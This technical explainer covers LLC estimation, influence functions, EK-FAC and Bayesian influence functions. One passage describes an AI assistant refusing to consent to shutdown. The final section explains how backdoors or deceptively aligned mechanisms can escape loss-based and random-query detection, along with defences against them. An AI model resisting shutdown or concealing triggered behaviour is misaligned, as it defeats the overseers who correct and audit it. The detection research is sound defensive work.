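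After discarding the early steps, the researcher averages the loss over the rest and computes

estimated λ = nβ·[average of L_n over the samples − L_n(w*)]

This works because of the volume law. When m is 1, the volume of settings whose loss is about K above the minimum is proportional to K^(λ−1), and the posterior weights each setting by e^(−nβK). Ignoring γ, the average of K is then λ/(nβ), so multiplying it by nβ gives λ. Lau and colleagues set β to 1/ln n, which comes from Watanabe's theory. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,400, so if the average loss rises from 2.000 to 2.001, the estimate is about 72.

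The sampler needs careful tuning. If its steps are too small or too few, the loss doesn't reach its typical level and the estimate is too low. If the steps are too large, the estimate is too high or the calculation diverges. The estimate can also be negative if the sampler finds a lower loss than it started with, which often means that w* wasn't a minimum. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) offers a different volume measure that avoids some of these problems. It uses KL divergence from the original model's predictions instead of loss, so the weights don't have to be at a minimum, and it needs only a few samples.

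### How accurate the estimates are

Researchers can check an LLC estimate only in models whose true LLC they know. The largest of these are deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix after another with nothing in between. The smallest case has two layers with one weight each, u and v, so an input x gives the output uvx. If the right output is always zero, the loss is proportional to u²v², as in the third row of the table above. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for the learning coefficient of any deep linear network.

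Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks in six size classes, from about 1,000 weights to about 100 million. They ran about 100 experiments in each class except the largest, which had 54. The estimates closely followed Aoyagi's values across the whole range, and they remained accurate when the researchers first had to find the minimum by training. This is good evidence that the method can work at scale, but the researchers tuned the sampler separately for each size class, and some runs diverged and gave no estimate. Deep linear networks also compute only linear functions, so the method could still be inaccurate on a transformer.

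For other networks, researchers can at best check whether estimates move in a sensible direction. Lau and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet18 with various learning rates, batch sizes and momentum values, using five random seeds for each. Most runs reached a training loss of about zero, so they couldn't be told apart by loss. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all produced lower LLC estimates and better accuracy on new images. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also credits the LLC with separating models that have similar training losses.

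Estimates for large language models are much less reliable. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons. The conditions under which SGLD provably samples from the right distribution don't hold for all neural networks. The estimate in principle shouldn't depend on the inverse temperature, but in practice it does, and the value that theory recommends makes the sampling unstable. The estimates for Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights were only in the hundreds, which Urdshals and colleagues call unrealistic.

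An example with a single weight shows how the settings can produce such a bias. If the loss is w², the true LLC is 1/2, but the estimator gives nβ/(2nβ + γ). Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300, which gives 0.08. If the loss is 100w² instead, the true LLC is still 1/2, but the estimate is 0.48. With these settings, the estimator counts steep directions and largely misses gentle ones.

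The samples aren't very close to the trained model either. At nβ = 30, an estimate of 100 means the average loss rose by 3.3, which cuts the typical probability of the right token by a factor of about 28. But the theory describes what happens as the excess loss approaches zero. For these reasons, Urdshals and colleagues mainly compare checkpoints of a single model with the sampler's settings held fixed. They assume the bias is similar at every checkpoint, which is plausible but unproven.

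### Description length and compression

The LLC also determines how concisely someone can describe data with the help of a singular model. Urdshals and colleagues prove that some two-part code, of the same kind as the one behind epiplexity, exceeds the ideal code, which uses the true distribution, by

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

where n is the number of examples. With a million examples, log₂ n is about 20, so an LLC of 100 costs about 2,000 bits. A regular model with 1,000 weights has an LLC of 500 and costs about 10,000.

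To build the code, the sender and receiver agree on a finite list of distributions, spaced so that every distribution in the model is within a KL divergence of ε from one on the list. They give shorter names to distributions that more weight settings reproduce. Each name takes log(total volume / V(ε)) bits, where V(ε) is the volume of the low-loss region. The best spacing is proportional to 1/n, because a finer list would lengthen the names to make distinctions that n examples can't support, and a coarser one would lengthen the encoded data. Putting ε = 1/n into the volume law gives the λ log n term.

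The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and that the model can represent the true distribution exactly. Consecutive words aren't independent, but Urdshals and colleagues argue that treating each full context window as one example is reasonable for pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text.

They then offer a looser argument about compressing the weights themselves. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values. Rounding is harmless if the rounded weights stay in the low-loss region, so a model with a higher LLC, and hence a smaller region, should need finer rounding. To leading order, the number of bits needed per weight is

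(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

where d is the number of weights and ε is now the tolerated rise in loss.

They tested this on Pythia checkpoints from training steps 2,000 to 90,000. For each checkpoint they found the smallest number of rounding intervals that kept the rise in loss within 0.5, then compared it with the estimated LLC. They also tried other ways of compressing or perturbing the weights:

| Change to the weights | Result as the estimated LLC rose |
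|---|---|
| Rounding, with the range chosen to minimise loss | Intervals needed rose along a straight line over selected checkpoints (R² of 0.98 or more) |
| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | Intervals needed rose, but straight lines fitted less well |
| Replacing matrices with products of smaller ones | Models mostly became harder to compress, but the 6.9-billion-weight model levelled off late in training |
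| Noise in proportion to each weight | Models mostly tolerated less noise |
| Noise of equal size for every weight | No simple pattern |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining | Loss curves too irregular for a comparison |

An R² of 0.98 means that the line accounts for 98% of the variation, a very close fit for two quantities measured so differently. But the researchers chose which checkpoints to include in each fit. Both quantities also rise during training, and plotting the number of intervals against the training step gives curves of a similar shape, so part of the agreement could come from anything that changes steadily as a model trains.

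The fit doesn't confirm the formula either. The formula predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of intervals, but the reported lines are for the number of intervals itself. Its absolute predictions are also far off. With an LLC of 300, a billion weights and a tolerance of 0.5, the leading term is less than a millionth of a bit per weight, while the rounding scheme can't use less than one bit. The experiments do support estimated LLCs as a sensible way to rank the checkpoints of one model, and most applications need only a ranking.

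### Programs with the same answers

Murfet and Troiani (2026) argue in *Programs as Singularities* that loss geometry can distinguish two mechanisms whose outputs agree, at least for Turing machines. The results above do not show this. A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer. At each step it reads a symbol on a tape, and a table of rules determines what it writes, which internal state it enters and which way it moves. A universal Turing machine can simulate any Turing machine by reading that machine's rules from another tape.

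Programs are discrete, so to allow small changes, Murfet and Troiani replace each entry in a program's rule table with a set of probabilities. For instance, "enter the accept state" might become "enter the accept state with probability 0.99 and the reject state with probability 0.01." The universal machine draws a fresh sample every time it uses the entry, so an error can affect one use and not the next. An ordinary program is the special case in which every error has probability zero. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the right answer after a fixed number of steps, so every program that answers all the inputs correctly minimizes it.

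Near such a program, the loss has the same LLC as a simpler function H, the average over inputs of the squared probability of a wrong answer. Let g_i(x) be the number of ways in which a single error of type i makes the answer to input x wrong. Murfet and Troiani prove that

∂²H/∂w_i∂w_j = 2 × the average over inputs of g_i(x)·g_j(x)

where w_i is the probability of error i. The curvature therefore reflects which parts of a program affect which inputs, and whether two parts affect the same ones.

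Suppose that the two adders from earlier, the lookup table and the carrying algorithm, are both programs of this kind, that each entry can go wrong in one way, and that unused entries have no effect. Each of the table's 10,000 entries affects only its own sum, so there are 10,000 independently curved directions and the LLC is 5,000. If the carrying algorithm uses 200 entries, its LLC can't exceed 100. The two programs give the same answers, but their geometries differ so much that the free-energy formula overwhelmingly favours the algorithm.

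Murfet and Troiani's worked example is a program that accepts any string of As and Bs containing at least one A. It starts in the reject state and moves right past each B. When it reads an A, it enters the accept state and stops moving. It has six rules, one for each combination of two states and three symbols (A, B and blank). Each rule can go wrong in five ways, which gives 30 directions. Murfet and Troiani ran the program for two steps on the inputs A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB.

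Of the 30 possible errors, 24 can't change any answer on their own. For example, it doesn't matter what the program writes over an A, because it has already accepted. But an error in the rule that keeps it in the accept state while it reads an A can make it wrongly reject A, AB and AA. The remaining errors overlap in their effects. Failing to accept on first reading an A affects only the input BA, in one way. Staying put instead of moving right past a B also affects only BA, in two ways. Because the effects are proportional, raising the second error's probability while lowering the first's by twice as much leaves H flat to second order. (At the program itself, the first probability can't be lowered because it is already zero.) Another overlap of this kind leaves only four of the 30 directions with any curvature.

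This example connects geometry to a program's workings, but it doesn't compare the full geometry of two programs. Murfet and Troiani also examine a second program for the same task, found by automated search, that overwrites the symbols it reads. They compare the two programs along a single direction, failure to accept on first reading an A, and find identical curvature. A match in some directions therefore doesn't show that two programs work alike.

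Two kinds of program structure provide more general evidence. If a program sorts its inputs into two groups and handles them with separate rules, an error in one set of rules can't affect the other group, so the Hessian has a block of zeros. A program that corrects its own errors has a flatter loss. If it can withstand any C errors from a chosen set of d possible errors, its LLC is at most d/(2(C + 1)) when only those errors can occur. The 24 harmless errors above give a bound of 6, half the bound without error correction. The bound doesn't extend to the full space of errors, because an error in the last step comes too late to correct.

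### From Turing machines to trained networks

Part of the theory carries over directly to neural networks. They are singular, and the free-energy formula applies to them whenever Watanabe's technical conditions hold. Two networks with the same outputs can therefore have different LLCs. But neural networks still lack an equivalent of g_i(x), a general account of what each feature of a network's loss geometry tells us about its computation. Murfet and Troiani present the extension to neural networks as a hypothesis.

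They deliberately built the connection for Turing machines by making each small change to the weights correspond to a chance of misreading an instruction. They note that most other ways of representing programs in a continuous space would have no such connection. A weight in a transformer isn't an instruction, and changing it may disturb many unrelated computations.

The geometry also depends on the machine that runs the program. Murfet and Troiani imagine a universal machine that recognises a certain piece of a program and looks up its result instead of running it. The answers stay the same, but errors inside that piece no longer have any effect, so the geometry no longer reflects the piece's structure. A neural network's architecture plays a role similar to the machine's. Two networks with different architectures could implement the same algorithm and have different LLCs, which makes LLCs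 hard to compare across architectures.

Even within one architecture, the LLC reduces the geometry of the loss to one number. The toy losses (u + v)² and u²v² both have an LLC of 1/2, although the first has a single line of minima and the second has two lines that cross. Covariances between the losses on different inputs keep more detail, because they show which losses rise together when the weights move. If two networks of the same design have different true LLCs on the same data, that is evidence that they differ internally, even if their outputs match. But equal LLCs don't show that the networks use the same mechanism, and with present sampling methods a small difference between two estimates may come from the sampler.

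## How influence functions and related measures work

Influence functions connect the loss on one input to the loss on another. The classical version is derived from how the trained weights would change if one training example counted slightly more.

### Reweighting one example

Let L(w) be the sum of the losses on all training examples, and suppose that training has found the weights w* that minimise it. The gradient of L is then zero at w*. If example i gets a small extra weight h, the minimum moves to w* + Δ, where

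∇L(w* + Δ) + h·∇ℓ_i(w* + Δ) = 0

and ℓ_i is the loss on example i. When h is small, Δ is small too. The first term is then about HΔ, where H is the Hessian of L, and the second is about h·g_i, where g_i is the gradient of ℓ_i at w*. Solving for Δ gives

Δ ≈ −h·H⁻¹g_i

Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on another input j, and dividing by h, gives the classical influence function:

influence of i on j = −g_jᵀ H⁻¹ g_i

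Here g_i is the direction in which example i pushes the weights, H⁻¹ determines how far they can move given the rest of the data, and g_j converts that movement into a change in the loss on j. A negative value means that giving example i more weight in training would lower the loss on j. Koh and Liang explain that an example has more influence when it pushes in a direction of little variation, because the weights can move that way without raising the loss much on the other examples.

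The simplest case is an average. Suppose the data are 1, 2 and 6, the model is a single number w, and the loss on each example x is ½(w − x)². The best w is the mean, 3. The Hessian is 3 and the gradient for the 6 is −3, so the formula predicts that adding a second 6 would raise w by 1, to 4. The true mean of 1, 2, 6 and 6 is 3.75. The formula also predicts that removing the 6 (h = −1) would lower w to 2, but the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5. The formula is exact only for infinitesimal changes, but one example is a small change in a large dataset.

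Influence functions come from robust statistics, which studies how far a few odd observations can distort an estimate. Frank Hampel described the influence curve in 1974, and R. Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg developed related tools for regression. Their datasets were small; one from 1980 had 24 observations and ten parameters. Koh and Liang brought the method to deep learning in 2017. They approximated H⁻¹g by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the Hessian H, without ever writing H out. Each multiplication takes about as long as computing a gradient.

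One experiment compared two models trained to tell dogs from fish, an image network called Inception and a simpler classifier called a support vector machine. Both correctly recognised the same picture as a fish. The support vector machine depended on training images that were close to the picture pixel by pixel. Pixel similarity mattered much less for Inception, and some of the training images that most helped it recognise the fish were of dogs. Influence functions can therefore show that two models use their training data differently even when they give the same correct answer.

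In another experiment, Koh and Liang deliberately skewed the data for a model that predicted hospital readmissions, leaving only four children in the training set, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then made wrong predictions for many other children. The cause was hard to see from the model's weights, because 14 of the 127 input features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. But influence functions showed that the four children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

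### What damping changes

The classical formula needs the inverse of the Hessian, which doesn't exist for a singular model. If a new example's loss kept falling along a flat direction, such as the one in the toy loss (u + v)², giving the example even a tiny weight would move the minimum along that direction without limit. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the gradient isn't zero and the curvature can be negative in some directions.

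The usual remedy is damping, which replaces H with H + λI. This adds a positive number λ to the curvature in every direction, just as adding a penalty of (λ/2)·‖w − w*‖² to the loss would. Koh and Liang used a λ of 0.01 for a small image network that hadn't finished training.

Damping makes the formula computable, but it also changes what it estimates. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) describes the new target as the proximal Bregman response function. This function gives the weights that would lower the loss on the new example while staying close to the trained weights and changing the model's other outputs as little as possible. The paper replaces H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, G, which is computed as if the network's outputs changed linearly with the weights. G never has negative curvature, so G + λI always has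 an inverse.

The new target, the proximal response, describes changes near the finished model, while retraining from scratch could produce a quite different model. Grosse and colleagues expect their method to miss nonlinear events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits. They checked their estimates against the proximal response but did not settle how well that response captures what happens in training.

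### How EK-FAC handles large models

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its curvature matrix has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang's approach avoids storing the matrix but can take thousands of steps per query. Grosse and colleagues instead used EK-FAC, or eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, which Thomas George and colleagues had introduced in 2018. It works as follows:

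1. Treat the layers as independent, so that each has its own curvature matrix.
2. Split each layer's gradient into two factors: the numbers entering the layer and the gradient at its outputs. If these are statistically independent, two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 can stand in for the matrix with a trillion entries.
3. Find the eigenvectors of the two small matrices. Together they define a million directions in the space of the layer's weights. Measure the average squared gradient along each direction and use it as the curvature there.
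4. To apply the damped inverse to a gradient, express the gradient in those directions, divide each entry by its curvature plus λ, and convert back.

For this layer, EK-FAC stores about three million numbers. The gradients used to fit it come from tokens sampled from the model's predictions, not from the actual next tokens.

EK-FAC let Grosse and colleagues study models with up to 52 billion weights, whereas the largest model in earlier work had 300 million. They still needed the gradient of every training passage they wanted to score. Computing gradients for the whole training set would have taken as much compute as pretraining, and repeating this for every query would have been impractical. One shortcut was to score only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this misses passages related in meaning but not in wording. The other was to compress the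 gradients of many queries and hold them in memory, so that each training gradient could be computed once and used for all of those queries.

In one query, a user told an AI assistant that it was about to be shut down, and the assistant refused to consent. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-weight model, they included a scene in which the computer Hal pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay, and a passage about a man trying to survive in a desert. Grosse and colleagues take such results as a sign that role-playing comes from imitation, not sophisticated planning. The passages fit that reading, but the researchers searched only part of the training text. They also computed influences using the pretrained model, although a fine-tuned assistant had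 written the reply.

### From one setting of the weights to a distribution

Kreer and colleagues avoid the inverse Hessian by replacing the single best setting w* with the localized posterior. With the inverse temperature set to 1, this is

p(w) ∝ exp(−L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²)

Giving example i an extra weight h multiplies the probability of each setting by exp(−hℓ_i(w)), apart from rescaling. Settings that predict the example well therefore become more likely. The expected loss on input j becomes

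E_h[ℓ_j] = E[ℓ_j·exp(−hℓ_i)] / E[exp(−hℓ_i)]

where the expectations on the right are over the original distribution. The Bayesian influence function (BIF) is the rate at which this changes with h. By the quotient rule, its value at h = 0 is

BIF(i, j) = −E[ℓ_i·ℓ_j] + E[ℓ_i]·E[ℓ_j] = −Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_j)

If the losses on i and j tend to rise and fall together as the model's weights vary, giving example i more weight lowers the expected loss on j. This method doesn't require an inverse Hessian, and w* doesn't even have to be a minimum.

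The damped classical formula is the leading term of the BIF. Near a minimum, L(w) is roughly quadratic, so the localized posterior is roughly a normal distribution with covariance matrix (H + γI)⁻¹. If the individual losses are roughly linear there, then

Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_j) ≈ g_iᵀ (H + γI)⁻¹ g_j

and putting a minus sign in front gives the classical formula with γ as the damping. The next term depends on the curvature of the individual losses. It can be nonzero even when both gradients are zero, in which case the classical influence is zero.

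Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation doesn't hold for neural networks. With the toy loss u²v², for example, the Hessian at the origin is zero, so the damped formula treats u and v as free and independent. Samples from the localized posterior would instead tend to follow the cross-shaped valley, where u can be large only if v is small.

### Two weights and three inputs

Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and its total training loss is 2u² plus a constant. The trained weights are at u = v = 0. The Hessian is diag(4, 0), because the data determine u and leave v free. With a damping of 1, the covariance matrix of the weights is

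(diag(4, 0) + I)⁻¹ = diag(0.2, 1)

Now take three new inputs whose losses are linear near the trained weights. Input A has gradient (1, 0), B has (1, 1) and C has (0, 1). The covariance of two losses is 0.2 times the product of their slopes in u, plus 1 times the product of their slopes in v:

- Cov(A, B) = 0.2·1·1 + 1·0·1 = 0.2
- Cov(A, C) = 0.2·1·0 + 1·0·1 = 0
- Cov(B, C) = 0.2·1·0 + 1·1·1 = 1

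The corresponding influences are −0.2, 0 and −1. Reweighting B directly gives the same result. With an extra weight h on B, the minimum of 2u² + ½(u² + v²) + h(u + v) is at u = −0.2h and v = −h, so the loss on A falls by 0.2h and the loss on C by h. B shares one weight with A and one with C, but affects C five times as much because no training data constrain v.

The size of that effect depends on the damping, which the investigator chooses:

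| Damping | Cov(A, B) | Cov(B, C) | Correlation of A and B | Correlation of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.0096 | 0.010 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The free direction dominates the covariance when damping is weak. Strong damping makes the curvature of the training loss almost irrelevant, so the covariance is nearly proportional to the product of the two gradients. Some researchers use that product alone, called GradSim, as a measure of influence that takes little compute.

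Settings used in practice can be closer to the bottom row than one might expect. In one set of experiments, Kreer and colleagues used an nβ of 30 and a γ of 300, the same settings that can bias LLC estimates. At these values, the pull towards the trained weights outweighs the data in every direction where the average loss has a curvature below 10. Across their experiments, γ ranged from 300 to 50,000.

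Researchers often report correlations because a few inputs with highly variable losses can dominate the covariances. But correlations also depend on the damping, as the table shows. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses such correlations to follow influence through training. Because the localized posterior changes from one checkpoint to the next, the paper compares scores within each checkpoint and doesn't treat their absolute values as comparable between checkpoints.

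### The loss kernel

A BIF relates a training example to a query. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, compute the same covariance, without the minus sign, for any two inputs:

K(z, z′) = Cov(ℓ(z), ℓ(z′))

Neither input has to come from the training data, so the kernel can show which inputs a model treats alike. If entirely separate sets of weights handle addition and division, and the training loss is a sum of one part for each set, the covariance between an addition problem and a division problem should be zero. Inputs A and C above are an example, because each depends on a different weight.

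Two inputs can depend on the same weights and still have zero covariance. An input with gradient (1, −0.2) depends on both weights, as B does, but its covariance with B is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 because the two effects cancel. A single zero is therefore weak evidence of separate mechanisms, although a whole block of near-zero covariances between two kinds of input would be hard to explain by cancellation. Adam and colleagues present the kernel as a way to find hypotheses that other methods can test, since it measures correlation, not causation.

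### Susceptibilities

A susceptibility relates data to a chosen part of the network. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, start with a component, such as an attention head, and a small shift in the data, such as slightly more computer code. If q is the original distribution of text and q′ is the distribution of code, the shifted distribution is (1 − h)q + hq′. The susceptibility measures how the expected loss attributed to the component responds as h rises from zero:

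susceptibility = −Cov(φ, L′ − L)

L is now the average loss on the original text, and L′ is the average loss on code. φ is the rise in L when the component's weights change and all the others stay at their trained values. For a single token, L′ is instead the loss on that token in its context.

Baker and colleagues standardise the results for each component. A negative value means that changes to the component that raise the overall loss also tend to make the token less probable, which they interpret as the component *expressing* the token, or helping to predict it. A positive value means that such changes tend to make the token more probable, which they interpret as the component *suppressing* it.

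A positive value may only mean that a component helps with a token less than it helps with others, because standardising subtracts the component's average over all tokens. Suppose u in the two-weight model is a component, and three equally common tokens have losses that rise as 4u², u² and u². The average loss is then 2u², as before. With u's variance at 0.2, the covariances between φ and the three losses are 0.64, 0.16 and 0.16. Reversing their signs and then subtracting the mean gives −0.32, 0.16 and 0.16. The last two tokens now look suppressed, even though moving u makes all three less probable.

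The weight v accounted for the largest influence in the example above, but its susceptibility is zero for every token because changing v alone doesn't change the average loss. Influence functions are most sensitive to directions that the training data don't constrain, while a component made up only of such directions has zero susceptibility.

Baker and colleagues collect the susceptibilities in a response matrix, with a row for each dataset or token and a column for each component. If two heads respond alike to every kind of text, their columns are nearly proportional. Principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a table, can group heads that respond similarly and show which tokens they respond to. In a small transformer with 16 heads, one pattern accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second, so any finer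 specialization among heads must appear in the remaining 5% and 1%.

### Costs and sources of error

Kreer and colleagues estimate a BIF by drawing weight settings with SGLD, the noisy form of gradient descent described earlier. For each draw, they run the model on every training example and query of interest and record the losses, from which they compute the covariances. The loss on a passage is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so the same runs also give the influence of every token on every other. In Pythia-2.8B, these token-level influences linked "She" with its French translation "elle" and "3" with "three".

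| | EK-FAC | BIF |
|---|---|---|
| Work before the first query | Fitting the layer matrices, which grows with the cube of a layer's width | No fitting, but the sampler needs tuning |
| Work to score examples | Gradients of the training examples | A run of every example and query at every draw |
| Extra storage | The layer matrices | The recorded losses |
| Error that more data or draws can reduce | Noise in the fitted matrices | Noise in the covariances |
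| Error that can remain | The independence assumptions | Bias in the sampler and its settings |

Whether the BIF or EK-FAC is faster depends on the task. Kreer and colleagues scored 400 training passages against 18 queries on Pythia models, using 2,000 draws. For the largest models, the BIF was about 100 times faster, mainly because EK-FAC first had to be fitted to a million text samples. The fitted matrices for Pythia-2.8B took up 41 GiB, but an investigator can reuse them for later queries. On an image network with only about two million weights, EK-FAC was about five times faster.

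The BIF's advantage would also disappear in a search through a large training set. The Pythia comparison required running the model on 418 passages for each of 2,000 draws, a total of 836,000 runs. With a million training passages, the same number of draws would require two billion runs. EK-FAC would need about a million gradients, which many queries could share.

The errors are harder to compare. EK-FAC's independence assumptions distort its results no matter how much data is used to fit it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes the covariance computed from sampled weights as an unbiased estimate of the BIF. That is true if the samples come from the localized posterior itself, but SGLD only approximates that distribution, as it does for LLC estimates. Kreer and colleagues also note that nobody has a rigorous way to choose the inverse temperature or γ.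 More samples can't fix a poor choice, because those settings are part of the BIF's definition.

The two methods can disagree about whether an example helps or harms. Pictures of oranges lowered the loss on a picture of a lemon according to the BIF, but raised it according to EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both could be right, because oranges may help a network recognise fruit in general while making it harder to tell a lemon from an orange. They haven't tested this explanation, and an error in either method could produce the same disagreement.

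Susceptibilities cost more because each component needs its own sampling run, which varies only that component's weights. Each draw requires a training step and running the model on every probe dataset. Baker and colleagues spent about $2,000 on all 384 attention heads of Pythia-410m at one checkpoint, and about $5,000 on those of Pythia-1.4b.

### What the methods assume about the network

The classical influence function and the BIF apply to any network with suitable derivatives, but EK-FAC depends on how each layer computes its output. James Martens and Roger Grosse first derived its predecessor, K-FAC, for networks of fully connected layers. Convolutional and recurrent networks use the same weights at many positions, so extending the method to them required further assumptions. Transformers reuse their weights at every token, and Grosse and colleagues had to adapt the method again. They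 analysed only the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each token separately, and left out attention.

EK-FAC can handle the ordinary weight matrices that make up much of an attention layer, so Kreer and colleagues are only partly right to list attention among the things it can't cover. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) fitted EK-FAC to both the attention and MLP weights of a small transformer. Leaving out attention lowered the accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523. A layer that doesn't multiply its input by a weight matrix would still need a new derivation.

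The BIF can in principle be computed over all the weights, but Kreer and colleagues let only the attention weights vary in most of their language-model experiments. Their scores could therefore miss influence that runs through the MLP weights, just as those of Grosse and colleagues could miss influence through attention. The loss kernel can also be computed by sampling all the weights or only some.

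Researchers have to choose a model's components before they can compute susceptibilities. Any set of weights fits the definition, so the method can be applied to an unfamiliar architecture, but researchers still have to judge which sets are worth measuring. Baker and colleagues chose attention heads, which earlier research had shown to be meaningful units in transformers. If a computation used half the weights of one head and half of another, no column of the response matrix would correspond to it.

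## Why a concealed mechanism can escape both outputs and loss

A dormant mechanism may leave no trace in any of the measures described so far if the probe set doesn't include its trigger.

### Rare triggers and random queries

Suppose a model misbehaves on one input in a million. An investigator draws inputs at random and would recognise the misbehaviour on sight. The chance of seeing it at least once in N queries is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^N:

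| Random queries | Chance of seeing the misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |

A general bound from He and colleagues gives the same three million. They define the information distance D of a claim as the average evidence each trial provides against the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false. An experiment can establish the claim only if D is positive, and it then needs at least ln(1/α)/D trials on average, where α is the accepted chance of error. If the claim is that a model misbehaves on fewer than one input in a million, the nearest model that would make it false misbehaves at exactly that rate, so each good answer from a clean model provides about 10⁻⁶ units of evidence. With α at 5%, the bound is ln 20 times a million, or 3.0 million trials, no matter how one analyzes the random queries.

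These numbers are optimistic in some ways. If the trigger is a password that never occurs in ordinary text, no number of random queries will find it. The misbehaviour might also look like an ordinary mistake. But an investigator who suspects a particular kind of trigger, such as a date, can search for it directly and may need far fewer queries.

Average loss is an even weaker signal. Suppose the misbehaviour raises the loss on the trigger input by 20, which divides the probability of the right token by almost 500 million. If one input in a million is a trigger, the average loss rises by only 0.00002. If individual losses have a standard deviation of 1, an average over 100,000 inputs has a sampling error of about 0.003, which is 160 times as large. Even if the sample included one trigger, its average would rise by just 0.0002, although the increase of 20 would be obvious to someone reading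 the individual losses.

### Weights that ordinary inputs never use

Access to the weights doesn't necessarily help. Divide the weights into two groups, a and b, where a does the ordinary work and b has an effect only when the trigger is present. On a probe set without triggers, the average loss L depends on a alone. If the sampler uses the same kind of data, the localized posterior splits into two factors:

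p(a, b) ∝ exp(−nβ·L(a) − (γ/2)·‖a − a*‖²) · exp(−(γ/2)·‖b − b*‖²)

Only the pull towards their trained values limits the weights in b, and moving those weights doesn't change the losses on the probe inputs. Every direction in b is therefore flat, so b adds nothing to the LLC. It also doesn't change the covariance between any two probe losses, so the loss kernel and the BIFs among those inputs are the same as they would be without b. A component made up entirely of weights in b has zero susceptibility, as the free weight v did earlier.

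The LLC depends on the data distribution, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out, so adding triggers at their natural rate would in theory reveal b. If b is a single weight and the loss on trigger inputs rises as b², it adds 1/2 to the true LLC, however small the curvature. But with the settings Urdshals and colleagues used, an nβ of 30 and a γ of 300, a one-in-a-million trigger adds only 0.0000001 to the estimate.

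The argument's weakest step is the assumption that b has no effect at all on ordinary inputs. A model has to check every input for its trigger. Suppose a unit scores how closely each input resembles the trigger, subtracts 5, and replaces any negative result with zero. If ordinary inputs score at most 2, small changes to the weights leave the unit's output at exactly zero, and the argument holds. A larger change could push the score above 5 and activate the hidden behaviour on ordinary inputs, which would raise their loss. Many networks instead use smooth functions that approach zero without reaching it, so b would always have a slight effect.

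Rare behaviour doesn't require rarely used parts. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a logical formula whose output differs from that of a much simpler formula on only one input. With 21 yes-or-no variables, that is one input in about two million. Yet every gate in the formula receives each possible combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs. If a network worked like this, disturbing its weights would change ordinary answers, so the extra machinery could affect the loss geometry. But nothing in the geometry would connect that machinery to a trigger.

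### Measuring a suspect input

Including a trigger input in the probe set changes the result. In the earlier model with two weights, suppose u handles ordinary inputs and the free weight v carries a hidden mechanism. Input A is an ordinary sum, and its loss depends only on u. Input B is a similar sum with the trigger added, so its loss depends on both weights. Without the trigger, B's loss would also depend only on u, and the correlation between the two losses would be 1. With the trigger and a damping of 1, the correlation is 0.41. B's loss also has six times the variance of A's, because ordinary data don't constrain v.

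An investigator who happened to measure B would therefore see that it relies on something ordinary sums don't use. But a question in a language missing from the ordinary data might produce the same pattern, so an unusual covariance is a reason to investigate the input but doesn't prove that the model has a concealed mechanism.

### Static and dynamic detection

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, distinguishes static from dynamic detection in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. Static detection means determining whether a model contains a hidden behaviour without being given any particular input. Dynamic detection means determining, while the model is in use, whether a given input triggers that behaviour. The dormant argument above is about static detection, while measuring input B is a form of dynamic detection.

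A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently when a secret trigger is present. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that an AI system reasons about its training and performs well unless it finds clues that training is over. In ARC's analogy, those clues are the trigger, and an honestly cooperative model is the unmodified one. The main difference is that ordinary training, rather than an attacker, produces the deceptive model.

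Christiano and colleagues study dynamic detection as a game. An attacker chooses a function f that gives yes-or-no answers, then receives a random trigger and builds a second function that disagrees with f on the trigger and on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to work out which. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could take any two functions that disagree somewhere and call either one the original, so the defender could do no better than guess.

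One of the defender's strategies closely resembles sampling from a localized posterior. The defender draws a function h near the received function f′, with probability

Q(h) ∝ P(h)·exp(−m·|h − f′|)

where P is a starting distribution, |h − f′| is the fraction of inputs on which the two functions disagree, and m controls how close h stays. If h and f′ give different answers to the suspect input, the defender flags it. For the adder with the 7,777 rule, most nearby functions would lack the special rule if P doesn't favour it, and would give the correct total for 7,777 + 5.

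The strategy works because changing so few answers hardly changes which functions count as nearby. Christiano and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong verdict is at most e^(2mε) times the average disagreement between f and functions drawn from around it. If ε is one in a million, m is a million and the average disagreement is 0.1%, the chance is at most about 0.74%.

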